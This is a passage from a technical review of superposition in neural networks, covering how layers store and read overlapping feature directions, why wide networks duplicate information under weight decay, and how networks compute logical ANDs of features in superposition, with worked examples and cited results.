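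In larger versions of the experiment, the feature vectors formed regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues measured the fraction of a dimension given to each feature by dividing the squared length of its vector by the sum of the squared projections of all the feature vectors onto it. The fraction is 1 for a feature with a dimension to itself, 1/2 for each member of an opposite pair, 2/3 for each corner of a triangle and 2/5 for each corner of a pentagon. With 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, the fractions clustered around values like these after training. The researchers suspected that the regular shapes were partly peculiar to the toy model, whose features were independent and equally common, unlike those in real text.

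### How much width a readout needs

A layer's capacity also depends on how its features are read. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation is the additive model. Linear accessibility means that each feature has a fixed vector whose dot product with the layer's activations recovers the feature's value. They asked how wide a layer must be to satisfy both claims when at most k of its n features are active at once and every reading must be correct to within ε.

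Random directions give one answer. If no two directions have a dot product larger than μ, and active features have values between −1 and 1, the total interference in any reading is at most kμ. Keeping this below ε requires μ to be no larger than ε/k. Random directions are that close to perpendicular once the width reaches roughly

k² log(n) / ε²

ignoring a constant factor. Garg and colleagues proved that no other choice of directions does much better. If the layer is too narrow, some readout must pick up more than ε/k from at least 2k other features. At least k of these contributions have the same sign, so activating those k features together pushes the reading off by more than ε. The required width therefore grows almost with the square of k.

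A decoder more elaborate than a linear readout can work with a narrower layer. Classical results on sparse recovery show that, for k active features out of n possible ones, a width of about k log(n/k) is enough if the decoder can search for the feature values that reproduce the activation vector with the smallest total absolute value. Ignoring logarithmic factors, going from 10 active features to 100 multiplies the required width by about 10 for this search, compared with about 100 for a linear readout. In both cases, the required width grows slowly with the number of possible features. With a linear readout and a fixed number of active features, going from a thousand possible features to a million only doubles the width given by the formula.

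A network cannot run such a search in a single step, since a neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum and applies a simple function such as a ReLU. Garg and colleagues found that adding an offset and an activation function does not significantly increase the number of features a layer can store. Their result requires the readout to work for every combination of k active features. In the one-neuron example, a ReLU raised R² from 1/2 to nearly 1, but R² averages over inputs, so rare failures hardly affect it.

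They also showed that features can have almost parallel directions and still be easy to tell apart. This works when the vector used to read each feature is nearly perpendicular to the directions of the others. Suppose w(comma) = (3, 1, 0) and w(full stop) = (3, 0, 1). The cosine similarity between these directions is 0.9, but the vectors (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) read the two features perfectly because they are zero in the shared first coordinate. In the additive picture of parents and children, this coordinate could be a general punctuation feature.

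This arrangement makes signals weaker relative to noise. If both feature directions have length one, the vectors that read them must be about 3.2 times as long, so they amplify any noise by the same factor. Garg and colleagues prove that when all feature directions and reading vectors have lengths close to one and the permitted error is small, different features must be nearly perpendicular. But longer reading vectors can separate features with similar directions, so high similarity between two latents' decoder directions doesn't prove that the network confuses the features or has only one.

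### When features occur together

In further experiments, Elhage and colleagues grouped features into correlated or anticorrelated sets. The features in a correlated set were either all active or all zero, although their values when active were independent. An image classifier might have such a set for fur, ears and eyes. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature could be active at a time.

When the toy models had enough room, they stored correlated features along perpendicular directions, which keeps features that are often active together from interfering. Even in a larger model that used superposition overall, the features within each correlated set were almost perpendicular. With less room, correlated features ended up side by side, with positive dot products. With less still, two correlated features a and b collapsed onto a single direction that stored their shared component, (a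 + b)/√2, and discarded their difference, (a − b)/√2. Anticorrelated features tended to end up on opposite sides, where a ReLU can remove their interference.

In one experiment, a network represented three pairs of correlated features in two dimensions. When the features were very sparse, the network arranged all six in a hexagon, with the members of each pair next to each other. As the features became more common, the two in each pair gradually merged. Once the features were dense, the result matched principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that keeps the directions with the most variation and discards the others.

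A shortage of dimensions can therefore make a network merge two features into one, which is the opposite of splitting. The shortage does not explain why several punctuation detectors would point in similar directions. Comma and full stop features are anticorrelated on a single token, so these experiments suggest that their directions should be far apart unless they also share a general feature.

### Interference that helps

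Prieto and colleagues argue that experiments with artificial features make interference look worse than it is. They trained the same kind of autoencoder on about 1.6 million examples of real text, each a block of 20 lines or paragraphs from a collection of Wikipedia articles. An example had one entry for each of the 10,000 most common words in the collection, excluding words such as "the". The entry was 1 if the word appeared in the block and 0 otherwise. This setup, called Bag-of-Words Superposition, has the correlations of ordinary text, but the researchers still know exactly what every feature is.

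The autoencoder's reading of word i before the ReLU is

|wᵢ|²fᵢ + (sum over every other word j of (wᵢ · wⱼ)fⱼ) + bᵢ

The sum in the middle is interference, which would be noise if words occurred independently. But a passage that contains "December" is more likely than other passages to contain "Christmas", so a positive dot product between their directions adds evidence that is usually right. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

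In the extreme case, two features always have the same value f. One dimension can store both, with a weight of 1/√2 for each. The activation is then √2 f, and multiplying it by 1/√2 gives f. Half of each reading comes from the feature itself and half from its partner. No information is lost, because the two features never differ. In the correlated pairs of Elhage and colleagues, the values did differ, so merging them lost information. Real words fall between these cases, since many word counts approximately follow a smaller number of topics.

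Sharing also keeps the weights small. Storing n features while filtering out their interference takes n directions of length about one, so the squared weights add up to about n. Reconstruction from m shared components needs a total of only m, which is a tenth as much for 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions. Weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks the weights at every step, therefore favours the shared solution, as does a narrow layer.

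The trained networks fitted this account. With 200 dimensions, the word directions formed clusters for subjects such as sports and proper names. The science cluster contained smaller groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay. The twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, because neighbouring months appear together more often than distant ones. Although none of the month directions were perpendicular, a linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98. A two-layer transformer, trained to record which words had appeared so far in a text, also developed clusters and a circle of months.

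The word "Beatles" shows how the two effects can combine. When it was the only word in the input, the network barely reconstructed it. In real passages, its R² was above 0.5, and the other words improved the reconstruction in 81 per cent of the validation examples that contained it. Much of the evidence came from the names of the band's members. When those names appeared without "Beatles", the negative offset and the ReLU prevented some false positives.

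In these experiments, related directions arose without splitting. The inputs had separate words but no feature for the category "science", yet the directions for the science words came to share components. A researcher who averaged those directions could find something that looked like a general science feature. The autoencoder did use this shared direction to store several words at once, but it was not a parent feature that the network had broken up.

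A word's place in a cluster is also weak evidence of how well the network stores it. Words with an R² below 0.3 still appeared near others with related meanings. The shared direction can place a word in the right subject area even when the network cannot distinguish it from its neighbours.

How far this applies to a language model depends on what its activation vectors represent. Prieto and colleagues counted words over whole passages, where commas and full stops would be strongly correlated, but a single token can't be both. Related features could therefore be close together in vectors that represent the style or subject of a passage, but might stay apart in vectors that represent only the current token. The experiments also used the same weights for storing and reading features. Prieto and colleagues say they do not yet have a full mathematical account of when constructive interference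 outweighs filtering.

### Evidence from trained language models

Recovering more than 512 known features from a 512-neuron layer with a single decoder would demonstrate superposition directly. This is possible in toy models because researchers choose the features. In a language model, the features are unknown, so most of the evidence is indirect.

In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses* (2018), Arora and colleagues found that the embedding of a word with several meanings is approximately a weighted sum of vectors for its separate senses. They recovered those senses using about 2,000 directions shared across the vocabulary. This supports the additive model and suggests that a sparse method can separate meanings combined in one embedding. It doesn't establish how many features the embeddings contain, because the researchers chose the number of directions. The embeddings also came from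 simpler models than today's language models.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee and colleagues (2023) tested more than 100 features in seven language models, using probes that could use only a few neurons at a time. Early layers appeared to represent many features through combinations of neurons that each responded to several things, while some neurons in middle layers seemed dedicated to a single feature. Superposition predicts the early-layer result. But mixed responses can also come from a rotated code or from training in a network with more dimensions than it needs, as the next section explains. Ruling out these explanations requires evidence about the feature directions themselves.

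In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) tested a prediction about how a model's size affects its loss, a measure of prediction error. The loss of language models falls in a regular way as they grow. The researchers trained a toy model much like that of Elhage and colleagues, but with some features much more common than others. When the model stored only the most common features, its loss depended on how often the missing ones occurred. When it stored all of them with overlapping directions, the loss was roughly proportional to 1/m, where m is the model's width, for a wide range of feature frequencies. This is because the average squared dot product between directions is about 1/m when there are many more directions than dimensions, and squared interference accounts for most of the error.

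In Liu and colleagues' toy model, stronger weight decay reduced superposition, whereas Prieto and colleagues found that it encouraged features to share directions. These results are compatible because Liu and colleagues used independent features, so shrinking the weights mostly meant dropping some features. When words are correlated, the network can shrink its weights by having related words reinforce one another.

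The researchers examined four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and its output vector as the feature's direction. The average squared overlap between these vectors was roughly proportional to 1/m. After allowing for a part of the loss that does not depend on size, the rest of the loss fell as 1/m raised to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted power of 1.

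The fit is good, but other explanations remain possible. As with word2vec, the number of tokens in the vocabulary may not equal the number of features. Wider models also tend to have more layers, and Liu and colleagues say they don't know how much of the improvement comes from the extra depth. They also mention a rival theory in which loss falls as 1/m because of redundancy rather than superposition, as a wider network averages over more noisy copies of the same computation. They argue that this theory applies mainly to overparameterised networks, but we can't tell which theory is right from the exponent alone.

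The overlap measurements have a similar weakness. Random directions also have an average squared dot product of 1/m, so finding that value does not show that training arranged the vectors to limit interference. For linear readouts, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, compared the least interference possible for a given set of directions with the theoretical minimum for that number of directions and dimensions. Random directions came within 0.05 per cent of the minimum. All 40 decoder matrices they took from published models and SAEs were worse, by 0.6 to 20 per cent.

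Borobia and colleagues traced at least part of this excess to what the language model had learned. When they trained SAEs with the same method on a randomly initialised copy of a model, the interference fell to within about 0.7 per cent of the minimum. Clusters of related features could produce the excess by crowding some parts of the space more than others, but the measurements do not test that explanation. The results suggest that trained features are less evenly spread than the regular shapes in the first toy models, and that closeness to the theoretical minimum is poor evidence of superposition.

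Superposition can also be tested by comparing networks. If two networks stored the same features along different sets of overlapping directions, their activation vectors would look less alike than their features. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) derived this effect mathematically and confirmed it in simulations in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*. They then trained SAEs on existing vision and language models and found that the latents of different models matched better than their raw activations. Superposition predicts this result, but the latents could also match better without it if the part of the activations that the SAEs fail to reconstruct is the part that differs most between models.

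## Why networks with spare capacity duplicate information

A layer with more neurons than its task requires does not need to store features along overlapping directions, but training seldom leaves the extra neurons unused. Doimo and colleagues found that in several image classifiers, these neurons mostly repeated information already present in the layer.

### Random samples of neurons

The experiment used the last hidden layer. A final set of weights converts this layer's activations into class scores. The researchers kept a random sample of the layer's neurons, set the others to zero and, without retraining the network, measured how often it misclassified new images. They drew 500 random samples of each size. The table shows the sample size at which the network could classify almost all the training images correctly.

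| Task | Neurons in the layer | Neurons needed | Independent dimensions in the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even handwritten digits | 512 | about 50 | 2 |
| Photographs in 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 512 | about 100 | 12 |
| Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 1,024 | about 200 | 14 |

Above that size, the error on new images followed a simple rule:

error(c) − error(∞) ∝ 1/√c

Here c is the number of neurons kept, and error(∞) is the error of 20 full networks combined. Keeping four times as many neurons halves the excess over error(∞), just as taking four times as many measurements halves the typical error of their average. Below that size, the error fell faster as neurons were added, because they were still adding new information to the sample.

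Two further tests support this reading. Linear regression on a large enough sample of neurons predicted the whole layer's activations with an R² close to 1. The small remaining errors were almost uncorrelated between neurons, so the sample had missed only noise. Smaller samples left large, correlated errors. Doimo and colleagues call a large enough sample a clone, and the CIFAR-10 layer is wide enough to contain about five.

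A clone duplicates the layer's information rather than any particular neuron. Suppose every neuron mixed the same 12 quantities in its own proportions, plus a little noise. A hundred neurons would be enough to recover the 12 quantities and predict the activations of all the others, even if no two neurons were alike. The experiment therefore shows that the layer as a whole is redundant, not that a concept has five identical detectors.

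### Two conditions for redundancy

Clones appeared only in networks trained with weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. Without weight decay, the same architecture trained on the same images did not follow the 1/√c rule, and the regression errors stayed correlated throughout training.

The network also had to fit its training data completely. On CIFAR-10, the full network reached zero training error after about 160 passes through the data. Over the next 20 passes, random samples of 128 and 256 neurons also reached zero training error, and the error on new images fell slightly further. If training stopped too early, the samples did not become independent of one another.

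The networks could not fully fit ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. The widest one had 8,192 neurons in its last hidden layer but still misclassified about 8 per cent of its training images. It had no clones, and even a sample of 4,096 neurons could not reconstruct the whole layer, although samples could in the smaller tasks.

Whether a layer becomes redundant depends on the capacity of the whole network. Widening the earlier layers of a narrow network made its last layer redundant, even with the last layer's width fixed, but widening only the last layer did not. The networks studied in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025) had more than 10 million parameters, while CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have only 50,000 training images each.

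### What copies cost under weight decay

Weight decay seems to give a direct incentive to copy. Suppose the next layer needs the value of a feature multiplied by w. If one neuron carries the feature, its readout weight is w and the penalty is w². If n identical neurons carry it, each readout weight can be w/n, and the penalty falls to

n(w/n)² = w²/n

But each copy also needs incoming weights. Take a ReLU neuron with one incoming weight u and one readout weight a, both positive. It multiplies a positive input by ua, so ua must equal w. Because (u − a)² cannot be negative,

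u² + a² ≥ 2ua = 2w

If two weights, one in each layer, have a product of w, the sum of their squares is at least 2w, and it equals 2w when both weights are √w. If n copies split the product equally, each has a product of w/n and a penalty of at least 2w/n, so the minimum total is still 2w. When both layers are penalised, weight decay alone therefore doesn't favour any particular number of copies.

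Copying a longer chain of neurons makes the penalty larger. If each copy needs its own chain of L weights, the minimum cost of n copies is

L n^(1 − 2/L) w^(2/L)

For w = 8, this gives:

| Weights that each copy needs | Cost of one copy | Cost of eight copies |
|---|---|---|
| Readout weight only | 64 | 8 |
| Incoming and readout weights | 16 | 16 |
| A chain of three weights | 12 | 24 |

Weight decay favours using all copies of a piece of information if they already exist or if making them adds no weight penalty. If making them requires extra penalised weights, this effect disappears or reverses.

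### When averaging noise favours copies

Noise can provide a separate incentive. If each of n copies has independent noise with variance s², and each readout weight is w/n, the noise in the output has variance

n(w/n)²s² = w²s²/n

A single ReLU neuron with larger activations can sometimes do as well as several copies. Suppose n copies each have an incoming weight of 1 and a readout weight of w/n, and independent noise with variance s² is added to each activation. One neuron with an incoming weight of √n and a readout weight of w/√n gives the same output, the same noise variance (w²s²/n) and the same penalty on squared weights (n + w²/n). Noise of a fixed size is therefore not a reason to copy a neuron instead of amplifying it.

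Copies do have an advantage when the noise grows with the activation. Dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training, creates such noise. If it switches off half the neurons and doubles the rest, a single neuron contributes either nothing or twice the correct value, so the error is as large as the activation itself. Spreading the feature over n copies divides the variance of this error by n. Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2025) report in *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* that dropout and small initial weights both help neurons in the same layer form groups with similar outputs.

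Doimo and colleagues found clones in networks trained without dropout. The noise in these networks was each neuron's deviation from the shared signal, and this deviation was the same every time the network processed a given image. Amplifying a neuron's output also amplifies its deviation, so only averaging over different neurons reduces the error.

### How near copies become exact copies

If weight decay is neutral about the number of copies, it may seem odd that clones appeared only with it. A possible reason is that it is not neutral about differences between neurons. Suppose two ReLU neurons are active on the same training examples. On those examples, each behaves like a linear function. Multiply each neuron's incoming weight vector by its readout weight to get v₁ and v₂. The output depends only on v₁ + v₂, but the lowest possible penalty is

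2(|v₁| + |v₂|)

The weight decay penalty on two vectors with a given sum is smallest when they point the same way. If they have equal lengths and are 60 degrees apart, the penalty is about 15 per cent higher. Weight decay therefore pushes neurons that do the same job to align, but it doesn't determine how many of them there should be.

An experiment in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) fits this account. A network with 200 ReLU neurons first learned its four training examples. The neurons' sizes levelled off much later, after about 16,000 passes through the data, and their directions kept converging after that into two tight groups. However, four examples did little to keep the neurons apart, and a network trained on varied data might keep many more distinct directions.

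Exact copies do not give an SAE several features to find. If four identical punctuation neurons each have activation t, the activation vector contains

(t, t, t, t) = 2t × (½, ½, ½, ½)

This is one feature direction, and one latent can represent it, so duplication alone does not explain why an SAE has one latent for commas and another for full stops.

### Copies that leave the function unchanged

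Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, studied how far a hidden layer can change without affecting the network's output for any input. They showed that, in networks with one hidden layer, a broad class of such changes can only add, duplicate or rescale hidden features. An added feature may have no effect on the output, because its readout weight is zero or because several neurons cancel one another, but a probe could still detect it.

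Duplication can mislead researchers who compare networks by measuring how similar each network's activations are for different inputs. Suppose a network replaces one punctuation neuron with four copies, each with a quarter of the original readout weight. The output is unchanged, but punctuation now contributes four times as much to the dot product of two activation vectors, so a comma and a full stop will look more alike.

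Theiss and colleagues proved that the range of possible similarity scores grows with the width of the layer until it reaches a limit. For ReLU and related activation functions, that limit does not depend on what the network computes. If the test inputs are few enough compared with their number of dimensions, a wide enough network can come arbitrarily close to a perfect match with any reference pattern, or to its exact opposite, without changing what it computes.

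Choosing the smallest weights removes much of this freedom. Under a condition on how the neurons can share the work, Theiss and colleagues found that the minimum total penalty is

2(|β₁| + |β₂| + …)

where |βᵢ| measures the contribution of feature i to the output. This extends the earlier 2w result to many features, and again the minimum does not depend on the width. At this minimum, features that do nothing disappear. Each remaining feature affects the similarities in proportion to its contribution to the output, however many neurons share it. The number of neurons that respond to a concept is therefore a poor measure of its importance. In a network close to the minimum, their total squared activation would be a better one.

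In earlier work on duplicated neurons, researchers trained a large "student" network on data generated by a smaller "teacher" network. According to Theiss and colleagues, Şimşek and colleagues (2021) proved that, under certain assumptions, a student can match its teacher perfectly only if it reproduces the teacher's neurons, though it may also contain copies of them or extra neurons whose effects cancel. Martinelli and colleagues (2024) extended the analysis to more activation functions, but did not prove that these are the only solutions.

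For the activation functions covered by the stronger results, every feature of the smallest equivalent network also appears in the larger one, though its scale may differ. Extra neurons can therefore copy a general punctuation detector but can't replace it with separate comma and full-stop detectors. However, these results apply only when the two networks give identical outputs for every possible input. A network trained on a limited set of examples could still replace a broad detector with several narrow ones that agree with it on those examples.

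### Several features on one neuron

Even in a network with spare capacity, several unrelated features can end up on one neuron by chance. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) calls this incidental polysemanticity. An earlier account of the work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, describes a toy model in detail.

The model is an autoencoder like that of Elhage and colleagues, but with at least as many neurons as features. Training also penalizes the absolute size of the activations. This penalty pushes every nonzero weight towards zero with the same force, while the reconstruction error strengthens each weight in proportion to its size. For each feature, large weights therefore grow and small ones vanish, until a single neuron represents the feature. This is usually the neuron that started with the largest random weight for that feature.

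Two features have a 1/m chance of starting with the same strongest neuron. Half the time, their weights have opposite signs, and the neuron can then represent both, like the single neuron with two features described earlier. If the signs are the same, the features interfere, and at least one of them loses its place on the neuron. Since there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, the expected number of neurons with two features is about

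(n²/2) × (1/m) × (1/2) = n²/(4m)

With 256 features, the formula gives 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256 and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Experiments across this range of widths roughly matched it. Some neurons can therefore be shared even when there are enough for every feature. The expected number of shared neurons falls below one only when the number of neurons exceeds a quarter of the square of the number of features.

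This sharing is harmless partly because each training input contains only one feature, so two features on the same neuron never cancel. A reader of *Incidental polysemanticity* predicted that sharing would become much less common if features could occur together. The researchers replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together, but agreed that the effect was worth measuring.

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) also found in toy models that whether features share a neuron can depend on which local minimum training reaches. By changing the minimum, they made neurons respond to fewer features without increasing the loss. Adding neurons also reduced sharing but took more computation. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests separating the features by copying a shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights, adding a little noise to each copy's incoming weights and continuing training. The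 copies might then diverge, each keeping one feature.

A neuron that responds to two unrelated features is thus weak evidence that a layer has too few dimensions. The two features in the toy model have overlapping directions, and a ReLU can recover both, so they meet the two conditions for superposition given earlier, even though the layer has at least as many neurons as features. Shi and colleagues therefore treat incidental polysemanticity as a separate mechanism from the sharing that occurs when features outnumber dimensions.

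### Whether language models do the same

Large language models usually meet only one of the two conditions that Doimo and colleagues identified. Developers commonly train them with weight decay, but pretraining does not normally bring the error to zero. Many texts can continue in more than one reasonable way, so even a good model can't predict every next word with certainty. In this respect, language models are closer to the ImageNet networks, which had no clones, than to the CIFAR-10 networks.

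Pretrained language models probably have less redundancy of this kind, but Doimo and colleagues tested only image classifiers. Zero training error may matter mainly because it indicates that a layer has captured everything useful for its task. Parts of a language model could reach that point for simple properties, such as whether a token is punctuation, long before the model predicts text perfectly. The model might then store redundant copies of those properties while others had to share limited capacity.

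The closest tests on language models remove dimensions from their output vectors. *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact* (Takeshita et al., 2025) tested six text encoders, which turn a passage into a single vector, on 26 tasks. Removing up to half the dimensions at random had little effect on retrieval and classification. The paper also reported similar results for the vectors that large language models use to predict the next token.

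The amount of redundancy depends on the task. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, found that keeping only the first quarter of the dimensions reduced performance very slightly. For classification and clustering, keeping less than 0.5 per cent of the dimensions avoided a large loss. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) notes that the effect also appears in models that, unlike some, were not trained to work with shortened vectors.

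*Few Dimensions are Enough* (2025) reports similar redundancy in BERT, an older language model, after further training on specific tasks. The result may not carry over to pretraining, because a small labelled dataset is much easier to fit than a large body of text. The study did not test GPT models.

These results do not establish that the vectors contain copies, because superposition also spreads each feature over many dimensions. A random half of the dimensions should therefore work fairly well even without copies. Removing half of m dimensions and rescaling the directions to length one raises the average squared overlap between random directions from 1/m to about 2/m. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the typical overlap rises from about 0.016 to 0.022, which could have little effect on many tasks.

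A low intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which the vectors vary locally, is similarly ambiguous. *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings* (2025) estimated it for the input vectors of Pythia language models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. It was 90 to 98 per cent lower than the number of dimensions available, levelling off at about 98 per cent lower in models with 410 million parameters or more. But a layer that stores 10,000 features, with about 20 active on each input, would also have a low intrinsic dimension, because only about 20 feature values can vary around any one activation vector.

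The regression test that Doimo and colleagues used on image classifiers could separate the two explanations more clearly. If a layer contains many copies of a small amount of information, half its neurons should predict the other half with an R² close to 1. If it stores many independent features along evenly spread directions, its neurons should be nearly uncorrelated, and the R² should be close to 0. Correlated features would give values in between, so a useful test would also check whether the prediction errors are independent noise or contain information that the model uses.

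## How networks compute with features in superposition

A layer also computes new features for later layers to use. For example, a language model might combine "full stop" with "part of an abbreviation" to detect whether a sentence has ended. Storing a feature only requires adding its direction to a sum, but computing a new one usually takes a nonlinear operation, and a layer has only one per neuron. Computation in superposition means computing more nonlinear functions than the layer has neurons, by sharing neurons among them.

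### Why a sum cannot compute AND

Suppose that a and b are 1 when two features are present and 0 when they are absent. Their logical AND is 1 only when both are present. No weighted sum ua + vb + c can produce it. The result must be 0 when both features are absent, so c = 0. It must also be 0 when only one is present, so u and v are 0 as well, and the sum is then 0 even when both are present. A single ReLU neuron can do it:

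a AND b = ReLU(a + b − 1)

In an early example of neurons sharing this kind of work, Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to output the absolute value of each of its inputs. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), an exact solution takes two neurons per input. Neurons tended to specialise in one input when the inputs were often active, but individual neurons handled several when the inputs were sparse. Each input arrived separately, so the network did not have to compute with features that were already in superposition.

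### Computing every pair at once

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, studied a task they call universal AND, which is to compute the AND of every pair of n features. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons. Their construction uses sparsity to share neurons between pairs:

1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, with a weight of 1 for each connection.
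2. Give each neuron an offset, or bias, of −1. A neuron with two active inputs then outputs 1, a neuron with three outputs 2, and a neuron with one or none outputs 0.
3. To read the AND of a pair, average the outputs of all the neurons connected to both features.

A case with eight features, A to H, is small enough to work by hand. There are 28 pairs but only 14 neurons. To keep the arithmetic simple, the connections here are evenly balanced instead of random, and each neuron's name lists its four inputs:

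ABCD, ABEF, ABGH, ACEG, ACFH, ADEH, ADFG, BCEH, BCFG, BDEG, BDFH, CDEF, CDGH, EFGH

Every pair of features has three neurons in common, and every set of three features has one. Suppose that A and B are active. The neurons ABCD, ABEF and ABGH output 1, and the other eleven output 0. Four of the readings are then:

- A and B: ABCD, ABEF and ABGH average 1.
- A and C: ABCD, ACEG and ACFH average 1/3.
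- C and D: ABCD, CDEF and CDGH average 1/3.
- C and E: ACEG, BCEH and CDEF average 0.

Only the correct pair reads 1, and none of the other 27 reads more than 1/3. The readings rise as more features become active:

| Active features | Both features of the pair active | One active | Neither active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 or 1/3 |
| 3 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 0 or 1/3 |
| 4 | 5/3 | 1 | 1/3 or 2/3 |

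A threshold of 0.8 gives the right answer for every pair as long as no more than three features are active. When four are active, a pair with only one active feature has a value of 1. A pair with both features active has the same value when no other features are active, so no fixed threshold can give the right answer in both cases.

In the random version, each connection exists with probability p. If a pair has one active feature and k − 1 other features are active, its false reading is about (k − 1)p. Hänni and colleagues make p smaller as the layer gets wider, but slowly enough that every pair still has about (log n)⁴ neurons in common. For a fixed number of active features, they show that a width of about

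(log n)⁸ / ε²

keeps every reading within ε of the right value. This grows far more slowly than the number of pairs, but it describes only very large problems. With a constant factor of 1 and an error of 0.1, the formula gives fewer neurons than there are pairs only when n is above roughly 400,000. The eight-feature example suggests that sharing can pay off much earlier if the connections are well balanced and a larger error is acceptable.

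The same method works when the inputs are in superposition. A single weight matrix can read each feature along its own direction and then apply the random connections. The readings contain interference, so the layer must be wider. The theorem for this case gives a width of roughly √n, although the paper's abstract gives n^(2/3).

Errors can grow from one such layer to the next. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate the AND layers with error-correction layers, which round nearly whole values to the nearest whole number. A deep network built this way, with a width of about n^(2/3), can carry out a long sequence of logical steps on n features.

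### Combinations that nobody trained

The AND of two features may be readable from a layer that never learned to compute it. For example, suppose four neurons have no bias and have the input weights (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) for features a and b. A linear readout multiplies their outputs by ½, −½, −½ and ½ and adds the results. If only a is active, the first two neurons output 1 and the readout is ½ − ½ = 0. If only b is active, the first and third neurons output 1 and the readout is again 0. If both are active, the first neuron outputs 2, the others output 0, and the readout is 1.

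A wide layer with random weights has many neurons of each of these four kinds for every pair of features. Hänni and colleagues proved that, with high probability, a linear readout can recover the AND of every pair from such a layer before the layer is trained. A probe could therefore find "comma inside quotation marks" in a network that never uses that combination. They warn that some SAE latents may also match combinations that the network doesn't use in its later computation.

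### Computing a chosen list of functions

Universal AND makes the AND of every pair of features available, and the readout selects the ones that are wanted. But a real layer would have to pass a particular set of results to the next layer. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) asked how many neurons a network needs to compute any chosen list of N ANDs when the inputs, neurons and outputs are all in superposition.

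Storing N outputs can take as few as about log N dimensions when only a few are active at once. Adler and Shavit proved that computing them requires at least about √(N log N) neurons, and gave a construction that uses about √N · log N, ignoring constant factors. Going from 10,000 outputs to a million increases log N by half and √N tenfold.

The lower bound comes from counting the possible lists of ANDs. Each list is a different function, so it needs its own setting of the network's weights. Suppose there are 1,000 input features and the network must compute the ANDs of 10,000 of the 499,500 possible pairs, in a given order. Specifying the list takes about 189,000 bits. At 8 bits per weight, the network needs at least 23,600 weights, which would fill one square matrix for a layer of 154 neurons. If the order of the outputs does not matter, the same calculation gives 94 neurons. Storing features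 in superposition does not require specifying such a list, because the features can be assigned random directions.

The counting argument makes few assumptions about how the network works. It holds for any activation function, and Adler and Shavit extend it to networks that give wrong answers on a fraction of inputs. Converting the result into a number of neurons requires assuming square weight matrices, a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight. Their construction also assumes that features are either on or off and that only a few are active. Under those conditions it gives exact answers. Allowing k active features multiplies the required network size by about k2ᵏ and a logarithmic factor. Going from two active features to ten makes k2ᵏ 1,280 times as large.

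In this construction, each output has its own random set of neurons, and the layer sends both of that output's inputs to that set. Hänni and colleagues instead give each input a random set of neurons, and every pair containing that input reuses the set. The first arrangement suits inputs that feed only a few outputs, while the second suits inputs that feed many. Adler and Shavit report that, in their later work with Dan Alistarh, small networks trained in the ordinary way developed sets of neurons dedicated to outputs.

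### Why the two widths are hard to compare

With 1,000 input features, universal AND has 499,500 outputs. Ignoring logarithmic factors, Hänni and colleagues' theorem for superposed inputs gives a width of √1,000, or about 32, while Adler and Shavit's lower bound is √499,500, or about 707. These results don't conflict, because Hänni and colleagues count something different from what Adler and Shavit count.

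Universal AND is a single fixed function, so the weights do not have to specify a list of pairs. Each pair has its own readout vector, which does not count towards the width. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, points out that this readout effectively adds a second layer to the network. Adler and Shavit count everything needed both to compute the chosen outputs and to write them back into a narrow layer. Hänni and colleagues also allow a small error in each reading, whereas Adler and Shavit's construction removes the error.

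The closest comparison is between networks that pass N chosen results from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues need a width of about N^(2/3), while Adler and Shavit need about √N. For 10,000 results, that is about 460 neurons versus 100, again ignoring logarithms.

The lower bound implies that a layer of m neurons can compute at most about m²/log m features in tasks like these. Bricken and colleagues studied a 512-neuron layer, for which m² is about 262,000, and their widest dictionary had 131,072 latents. The bound has an unspecified constant, so we can't use it to determine whether that dictionary had more latents than the number of features the layer could compute.

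### Typical inputs and worst cases

These widths also depend on how reliable the computation has to be. In *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied random feature directions with a separate threshold unit for the AND of every pair of features. They measured the width of the stored vector, not the number of neurons. Each unit adds the readings of its two features and indicates an AND if the sum is above its threshold. Without interference, the sum is 0, 1 or 2.

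The results differ according to whether one wants few errors on average or no errors at all on nearly every input. When k features out of a much larger number n are active, the required width is k log n multiplied by the following factors:

| Requirement | Threshold of 3/2 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors close to zero | 16 | 4 |
| Every output correct on nearly all inputs | 8 | 2 |

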